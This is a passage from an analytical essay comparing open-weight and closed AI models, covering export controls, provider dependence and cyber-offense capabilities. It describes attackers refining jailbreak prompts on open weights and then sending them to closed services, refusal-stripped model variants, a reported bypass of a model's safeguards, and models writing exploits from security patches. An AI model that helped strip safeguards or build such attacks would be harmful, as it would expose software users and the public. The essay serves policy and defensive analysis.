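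This also complicates how researchers report flaws. In software, they usually tell the developer privately, wait for a fix, and then publish, so users can protect themselves by the time the flaw is public. A fix for an open-weight model doesn't remove the flaw from older copies, so an attacker can keep using the published description against anyone who hasn't updated. Hall and colleagues add that it may be unclear whom to tell. If a model can reproduce private records from its training data, the people concerned include the developer, the owner of the data and everyone described in it.

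Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also use open weights to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. With the weights, an attacker can calculate which changes to a request make the open model more likely to comply, try thousands of versions unobserved, and then send the best ones to a closed service. The same search on the closed service would be slower, and the provider might notice and close the account. Defenders can use the method too, and the provider of a closed model can at least apply the resulting fix for all its users at once.

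Closed models have the opposite weakness, because people outside the company may not see their flaws. Nobel and colleagues say that outsiders who can't verify a closed model's safety have to take the developer's word for it. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI products forbid or discourage research into vulnerabilities, and that some researchers have been told to remove parts of their findings. The GPT-4o episode shows that outsiders can discover a fault that appears in ordinary conversation. Backdoors can be harder to find. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier from examiners who can only query it, but their proof for examiners who have the weights covers only two simple kinds of classifier. This difference supports the critics of closed models and is a reason to let independent examiners see the weights, although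 a developer might arrange this without publishing them.

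## Whether open weights protect against dependence on a few providers

A customer who wants to be independent of a model's developer needs a copy of the weights to keep, whereas an outside examiner needs them only until the study is finished. The July 2026 letter was concerned with such customers when it called each closed provider a single point of failure. Six weeks earlier, an American export order had led Anthropic to switch off two of its most capable models worldwide in one evening.

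### Being read and being cut off

In security engineering, confidentiality means nobody can read data without permission, integrity means nobody has altered a system without its users' knowledge, and availability means the system works when people need it.

End-to-end encryption mainly protects confidentiality, because it removes the central point from which a carrier, a thief or a government could read everyone's messages. The messaging company can still close an account or have an outage that stops all messages. Open weights mainly protect availability and integrity, because they remove the central point from which someone could cut off every user or quietly change the model. They don't keep data confidential by themselves, because a customer who runs an open-weight model on a rented server still sends text to someone else's machine.

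Losing integrity can also mean losing confidentiality. GCHQ's "ghost" proposal, for example, would have left the encryption intact but stopped the messaging app from telling users about a new listener. Someone who has downloaded a model can detect tampering by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, with the hash of the published release. A match shows that the copy is faithful, but the original may still contain a backdoor.

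Customers of a hosted model cannot check its weights file because they do not have a copy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and by the next day it had reversed the policy, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

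### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model together. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive covering both, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

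Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed an individual licence before it could provide the models to any foreign country or foreign person "wherever located", according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

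Americans therefore lost a product that the order allowed them to use. In the 1990s, software companies had similarly weakened their domestic products to comply with export rules, but those rules never disabled programs people had already installed. Anthropic's customers had nothing installed, so a decision about future exports ended their existing use the same evening.

Two news agencies that saw Lutnick's letter described his reasons differently. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, though he cited laws about civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He may have named a type of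 danger without offering evidence that it was present, which would fit Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details.

The immediate cause of the export controls was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

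Anthropic first said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fuller account, adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order prevented almost no harm of the kind described in Amazon's report, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

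Anthropic was not a neutral judge, because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, supported Anthropic's account. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes her view that the prompts served defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation. Neither she nor Anthropic could rule out that the government had other evidence.

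On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable the next day. In return, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models".

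Fable also came back with another classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

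### What customers and defenders lost

Most customers lost little, since Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. Companies that had built Fable into their products faced more trouble. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that some systems adopt a provider's newest model automatically, so a company might be using Fable without having chosen to. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it advised companies to find every such connection and redirect or disable it. Even switching to another Anthropic model could require a company to repeat its validation and check what it had promised its own customers.

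Security teams had more to lose, because organisations with access to Mythos had been using it to look for vulnerabilities and test new ways of working. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said they had limited time to do this before attackers learned to make full use of such models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter saying that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". More than 80 people had signed it by 14 June and nearly 150 by 16 June. These predictions of harm date from the first days of the suspension and don't measure how many flaws went unrepaired because of it.

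The suspension also shows why a government might want a developer to keep the ability to switch a model off. Officials had a report from a large technology company that a new model's safeguards had failed, and they didn't yet know how badly. If the failure had been serious, switching Fable off would have protected people, and nobody could have switched off a model whose weights were already public.

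### The case against central control

Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy found it striking that one foreign government's order could "shut down a model overnight". He thinks a country has to be able to keep using critical technology during an international conflict, though it doesn't have to make everything itself. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin went further, saying in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that Europe had to develop and run capable models of its own. On 7 July, the European Commission conceded in an action plan that the most advanced models come mainly from outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use them, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026).

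A second American provider would have helped if the first had broken down, but it would not have removed the danger, because the same government can give orders to both. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that during the same weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

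Users who depend on a closed model can also be affected by disputes between its provider and a government, even if they have no part in them. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, as Reuters reported. Many people would approve of the refusal, but it meant that a private company had decided what a government could do with the technology, and the government then tried to punish the company.

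An outage at a popular provider cuts off all its customers at once, perhaps when they most need help with an attack. A provider's records also attract thieves, much as a store of escrowed keys would. Anthropic required that it keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admitted that this had real drawbacks. A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to trust a provider with those records. Open weights don't protect the model itself from thieves in this way, because anyone can download it without having to steal it.

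In *Europe has a chance to take control of its AI future*, Hovland makes the strongest claim for open technology, arguing that no foreign government can shut down open-source software once a European institution runs it on infrastructure it owns and operates. The argument also holds for model weights, but very few institutions own infrastructure that could run the largest models.

### Who owns the machines

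Kimi K3 has at least 2 trillion weights, well over twice as many as GLM-5.2. At one byte per weight, it needs at least 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so a customer would need at least 15 of them to hold the model, and more to serve many people at once. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, which would need 36 to 71 of these chips. Storing the weights less precisely can halve these figures, usually with some loss of quality.

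Most organisations would rent machines of this size. Z.ai already offers its models through Amazon Web Services, so a European company can use a Chinese model and still depend on an American cloud provider. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told a German science press service that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation to change this soon.

The EU relies on non-EU suppliers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, and many European companies aren't trying very hard to change that. In May 2026 the French defence company Thales and the Spanish telephone company Telefónica made agreements with Google Cloud. Francesca Musiani, of the French research centre CNRS, said in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most European businesses put productivity and performance ahead of full independence,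 though they were paying more attention to it.

Depending on a cloud company to host an open model still leaves a customer with more alternatives than depending on a closed developer. Customers could get Fable 5 back only after the Commerce Department lifted its order and Anthropic restored access, whereas any company with enough chips can host a copy of GLM-5.2. A customer who moves the model to another host gets the same behaviour and avoids the retesting that a different model requires. The table compares the arrangements.

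| What happens | Closed model on a hosted service | Open weights on rented machines | Open weights on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer or its government ends access | The user loses the model | The user keeps the model if the host may still run it | The user keeps the model |
| A cloud company cuts the user off | The user needs another route to the developer | The user moves the model to another host | Nothing changes |
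| Someone quietly alters the model | The user can only notice odd answers | The user can compare hosts' answers | The user can check the file |
| The supply of chips stops | The provider may ration access | Hosts may ration access | Existing machines work until they fail |
| The developer stops publishing weights | Nothing changes | The user keeps the old version | The user keeps the old version |

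Dependence on chips is the hardest to escape. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* reports that the United States already forbids Nvidia to sell its most advanced processors to China, and that some Chinese developers rent computers abroad to get around the shortage. Developers and users of open models may therefore need the same American supplier. A chip ban stops a company from expanding or replacing its machines, so it works more slowly than the order of 12 June, which took effect overnight.

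### Who supplies the next model

In 2026 the strongest open-weight models came mostly from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A European user who chooses one of these models to avoid US government control depends on the Chinese government for the next version.

Beijing began to reconsider that summer. In early July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for "security and controllability". Some observers took his call for openness as settling the question, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that China hadn't decided how to balance the two.

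On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of advanced models. Three tests would identify the largest or strongest ones:

- training that took at least 10^26 calculations;
- at least 2 trillion weights;
- a place among the world's top ten in certain rankings, which the draft does not name.

The draft also covers models trained on data the state considers important. The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent non-state groups from using the technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

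Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and cloud services, but developers would need approval to transfer some of the underlying technology abroad. Foreign customers might therefore lose the option of downloading models and have to rely on access that a government can cut off. A person briefed on the matter told Reuters that, in the worst case, developers might have to maintain separate domestic and foreign versions of a downloadable model. Foreign users would then have to find out what their version lacked.

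The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises quick procedures, including automatic licences, for exports that involve open-source AI, so it isn't a ban on open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. The consultation ran until 15 November, and a source told Reuters that China expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

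A developer can also stop releasing weights without being ordered to. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model in November without publishing the weights, so users couldn't download the full version. They connect the decision with the proposed controls, but keeping a flagship private also lets a company charge for every use. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in June that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing weights, and wanted Europe to have several developers of its own. Geiping thought Mistral, the best-known European candidate, had fallen far behind over the previous two years.

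### What a reserve is worth

None of this takes away a model that someone has already downloaded. A Chinese export rule can't erase a copy of GLM-5.2 in Frankfurt. A backup also doesn't have to be the best model. Hugging Face's investigators used an open-weight model that trailed the leading closed ones, because it was available and responded to their requests.

A simple calculation shows when such a reserve pays. Suppose that a company expects its main hosted model to be unavailable for d days a year. On those days, the open-weight model would be worth f a day and the best remaining hosted model would be worth a. If c is the yearly cost of keeping the open-weight model ready, including machines and testing, the reserve is worthwhile when

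(f − a)d > c.

In a hypothetical example, a company's closed model is worth 100 a day and an open-weight model is worth 70. If an interruption left the company with no hosted model for 18 days, having the open-weight model in reserve would be worth 70 × 18 = 1,260. Using the open-weight model all year instead of the closed one would lose the company 30 × 365 = 10,950. A company that cares only about interruptions would therefore do better to keep using the closed model and hold the open one in reserve.

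In June 2026, a was high for most people because Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's released models were still available. If Opus 4.8 was worth 90 a day to the company in the example, an open-weight reserve worth 70 would have added nothing. The reserve is useful when every suitable hosted model becomes unavailable at once, as could happen if the US government barred a whole country from American services, or when the user can't share its data with any provider. Such events are less likely than the loss of one new model, but a hospital or an electricity company has good reason to prepare for them.

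A downloaded copy kept in reserve becomes less useful over time, because attackers' tools and the software it has to examine keep changing. If a company can't get newer weights, its copy only gives it time to find another supplier. The company must also be legally allowed to use the copy. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which would stop a law-abiding American company from using its copy of one even though the copy still ran.

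Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could develop a rival to Fable or Mythos. He proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by the threat of trade measures. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have secured access on 12 June, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Access would therefore depend on the trade threats, which a country with a tolerable substitute could make more credibly because it would lose less if talks failed.

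An open-weight substitute doesn't remove the advantage of whoever controls the best models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws in software. When the Commerce Department chose which organisations could have it back on 26 June, a company left off the list could have continued its work with an open-weight model, but it would have been at a disadvantage to those that Lutnick had approved.

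## What open weights give attackers

Security teams wanted Mythos 5 back in June 2026 because it was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, which would also make it useful to an attacker. If an equally capable model had public weights, both security teams and attackers could use it, even if its developer or a government wanted to stop them.

### Hiding a crime and committing one

Encryption mostly helps a wrongdoer hide. A smuggler who encrypts his messages can arrange a delivery without the police listening, but he still needs the goods, a boat and a buyer. Even a ransomware gang, which uses encryption to lock its victim's files, first has to get into the computer some other way. A capable AI model can carry out the break-in itself by searching a program for flaws, writing an exploit (code that uses a flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants) and then moving through the victim's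 network.

How much open weights help an attacker depends on who the attacker is. An experienced government hacker may gain mostly speed. A novice may gain an ability he would never have acquired otherwise, and a gang of any skill level may be able to make a thousand attempts instead of ten.

Developers can't easily train a model to help only the defender, because both sides start with the same work. A maintainer can use a report of a flaw like Heartbleed to find which lines to correct, and an attacker can use it to find which request to send. The maintainer then has to repair the program and get the repair to everyone who uses it, while the attacker needs only one flaw that still works somewhere, so the defender loses the advantage that encryption provides.

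### Safeguards on a published model

A developer can't monitor downloaded copies of a model, and people who download it can often easily undo its trained refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of open-weight models in the summer of 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but this delayed the testers only briefly.

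Attackers don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search of Hugging Face for models with their refusals removed finds more than 8,000. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. The count is a poor measure of danger, because it includes many small models and many variants of the same one, and some people who download them are investigators whose legitimate requests a hosted model refused.

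Releasing a model's weights doesn't always remove much protection, because some developers apply little to begin with. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published the weights, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. Moonshot could still have added a filter or closed an account at that stage. Z.ai treated the period before publication as its last chance to act. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

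The largest models are too big for casual attackers to run at home, but attackers can rent machines, and the limit is temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the general performance of frontier models within a year.

### How far open models are behind

AISI's July study is the most detailed public measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. Of these, 18 required a technical background but little security experience, 25 required the skills of an apprentice, 19 those of a practitioner, and eight those of an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. For each open model, AISI then found the closed model that had performed about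 as well and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

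UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 did better, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI also tested how far it could get towards a working exploit for each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The best closed models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

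In October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking. In May, it had found a lag of only four months in general ability.

| Measurement | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
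| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they are based on different tasks. Open-weight models have come closer on short exercises than on long attacks, and a general index includes subjects such as mathematics, in which a developer may have caught up faster. Developers can also prepare for a particular kind of test. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities during training, and Axios reports that it then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 still trailed both models on a test of developing exploits, a lag that the CyberGym score alone would not show.

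The lag also depends on whether catching up means completing a task once or completing it reliably. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed it about three months later, in July, but in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models in earlier tests had succeeded in six or seven.

How much reliability matters depends on what a failure costs the attacker. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

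1 − 0.9^n,

which passes 90% at the 22nd attempt. A model that succeeds seven times in ten gets there on the second. (A rate estimated from ten runs could easily be half or double the true one.) The Last Ones had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so failures there cost only computing time. In a guarded network, 21 failed break-ins would probably attract attention.

Open-weight models cost less to run than closed ones in AISI's study. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents, so $1,000 would have paid for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone renting machines might pay more or less.

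All of these lags describe past progress. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February 2026 or earlier, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's longer lag in October would be consistent with frontier models having moved further ahead since then, but the two organisations used different tests, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

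### Zero Energy

After April, AISI built harder tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI took five months to build it with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate path for an attacker to find. AISI had expected no publicly released model to complete it in 2026.

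On 1 December AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) that two models had solved the range. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 runs, and the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that an unrelated fault didn't interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

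The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching. AISI had disabled a Windows password protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they began as if someone had already broken in, though without any passwords. The result is therefore much better evidence of what these models can do after a break-in than of how they would break in. However, AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the models' performance.

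Both Astra models are closed, and the public can use them only with safeguards. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach this level of ability during 2027. Adding Epoch's lag of six to seven months to mid-November gives a similar estimate, between mid-May and mid-June 2027. Counting from the older Astra model would give an earlier date. The estimate assumes that the lag holds for long attacks as well as for Epoch's tests, and that a developer with such a model publishes it, which China's draft export controls might prevent.

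Between July and November, OpenAI's newest model went from failing every run of Zero Energy to passing every one. When frontier models improve that fast, a six-month lag can leave open models far less capable, but it also means that a great deal of ability reaches the public over the next six months.

### Marginal risk

A test like Zero Energy measures what a model can do unaided. It doesn't measure uplift, because AISI did not compare human attackers with and without the model, and it doesn't show that releasing such a model would increase harm. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that a case against releasing weights has to show added risk compared with what people can already do using closed models or older tools such as web search.

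Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open weights. An analyst should describe the threat precisely, estimate the harm that already occurs without open-weight models, consider existing defences, present evidence that open weights make the threat worse, assess how hard it would be to defend against the additional harm, and state their assumptions. For example, a model that writes convincing fraudulent e-mails adds little risk if mail filters would stop the messages regardless of who wrote them. When they applied the steps to published studies of several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

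That was a fair criticism of the research in early 2024, and later studies have only partly addressed it. They show that open-weight models can now do work that once required a trained attacker, but hardly any measure how much more harm attackers do as a result.

People misuse closed models too, as supporters of open weights point out. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and government-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. In 2026, according to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Determined users had evidently got partway past the safeguards of a developer that takes the danger seriously.

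The same disclosure shows what a developer can do while it runs the model. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody would have been able to notice. Any count of known cases is therefore misleading, because companies can see misuse of the closed models they run, while most private use of open weights leaves no record. Anthropic's figures also can't include the misuse it missed.

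A banned user can also switch to an open-weight model. If it will do the same work, he loses only some time and perhaps some quality, so the safeguards on closed models help only to the extent that those models are better than the best open alternative. Anthropic used this reasoning in June when it defended Fable 5 by pointing out that weaker models offered the same help.

Marginal risk is the right measure for judging one release, but judging every release this way can miss the harm they add together. Suppose five developers publish models in turn, and each adds 4 units of harm to what was possible the day before. Together they add 20 units, though no single release looks serious. Two developers with equally good models can also each claim that the other's release will make its own harmless. President Clinton's 1996 order avoided this problem by declaring that encryption exports could do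 harm even where foreign products were available. But the order went too far, because it let the government restrict a product without showing that the restriction would keep anything from an enemy. It would be better to estimate how much harm a whole level of ability would add if it became public, before the first developer publishes a model that has it.

### When shared capability favours the defender

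If open weights make both attackers and defenders more capable, whether defenders gain more depends partly on how capable both sides already are, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their example of a country being invaded, adding soldiers to both sides helps the invader when armies are tiny, because the invader can find an undefended stretch of border. Once armies are large enough to cover the whole border, adding more soldiers helps the defender. They thought the search for software flaws could follow the same pattern, with growth on both sides favouring attackers at first and defenders later.

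A simple model shows why. Suppose that a program has N flaws. Attackers find each one with probability a, defenders find each one with probability d, and the two searches are independent. When defenders find a flaw they fix it, and the fix reaches a share u of the machines before attackers can use the flaw. The average machine then has

N × a × (1 − u × d)

flaws that an attacker can exploit. The table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally well.

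| Share of flaws each side finds | Fixes reach every machine | Fixes reach 90% | Fixes reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 50 |

If fixes reach every machine in time, a search improvement that attackers and defenders share helps attackers until each side finds half of the flaws, and after that it helps defenders. If fixes reach only half of the machines, every such improvement leaves the average machine more exposed.

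In this model, the effect of a release also depends on what defenders had before it. Suppose that fixes reach 90% of machines, and that defenders with access to a closed model already find 90% of the flaws while attackers find 30%. The average machine then has 5.7 exploitable flaws, and a release that brings attackers up to 90% triples that number to 17.1. If defenders had also been finding only 30%, the number before the release would have been 21.9, and the same release would have lowered it to 17.1 by bringing both sides up to 90%.

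Real searches aren't independent, and this favours defenders. Two people who run the same model on the same program will find many of the same flaws, so a defender who has the attacker's model can learn roughly what the attacker will find and fix it first. But programmers keep writing new code with new flaws, so the supply of flaws never runs out as it does in the table.

When AI researchers began to borrow computer security's arguments for publishing flaws, Toby Shevlane and Dafoe warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) against assuming that the conclusion would carry over to AI. Publication does less harm if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway or lack the skill to apply it. It does more good if defenders can absorb the knowledge and there is an effective remedy that is easy to spread. Software flaws often have such a remedy because a developer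 can send the same patch to everyone. No such patch exists for a model that helps people commit fraud, because the weakness is the victims' trust.

### How quickly repairs reach users

Even in software, a patch can help attackers at first, because it shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was while people who haven't installed it remain exposed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that its engineers usually keep detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

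Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce expertise, which gave users who were slow to update some time. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the dangers of the company's models, found that this expertise is largely no longer scarce. Given 18 recent Firefox security patches, Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight without help. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish.

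Mythos Preview was closed, but by 29 October Epoch AI had obtained a similar result with GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download. Firefox's developers publish source code changes before they release the next version of the browser. GLM-5.3 used security fixes from that interval to produce exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. In the model above, u was zero during that interval because no user had an update to install yet.

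Epoch's result doesn't show that anyone attacked Firefox users this way, and Mozilla can shorten the interval or hold back the most revealing changes. But it weakens one argument for relying on open models' lag behind closed ones. An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't have to match the best closed models at finding flaws, because he can wait for defenders to fix them and then attack users who don't have the fix yet. As defenders get better at finding flaws with closed models, he has more fixes to work from.

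Mozilla is nevertheless optimistic. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it says that security teams never expected to eliminate exploitable flaws and aimed only to make attacks so expensive that few could afford them, but that defenders now "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This is believable for Firefox, which has a finite amount of code, capable engineers and automatic updates. Firefox is heading for the bottom row of the table, with u close to 1. Hospitals, which install patches much more slowly, are in the right-hand column, or worse.

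The two sides of the public argument tend to have different organisations in mind. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Haigh's advice to British organisations is in effect an attempt to raise u. He wants them to remove internet access they don't need, patch exposed systems within hours instead of days, and replace or disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor.

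### Amodei's reply and the case of biology

In his answer to the July letter, published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei first opposes forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models. He argues that a ban would do nothing against misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for conquest or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights were public. The most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army.

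He therefore proposes to keep advanced chips from China and to act against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). He would also require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so readers have reason to be sceptical of them. The tests would apply to Anthropic too, but they would constrain developers of open weights more, because a closed developer whose model did badly could add safeguards and still sell access.

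Amodei thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse, and he gives biology as an example of a field where broad access could help attackers more than defenders. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending a population would take years even if everything went well.

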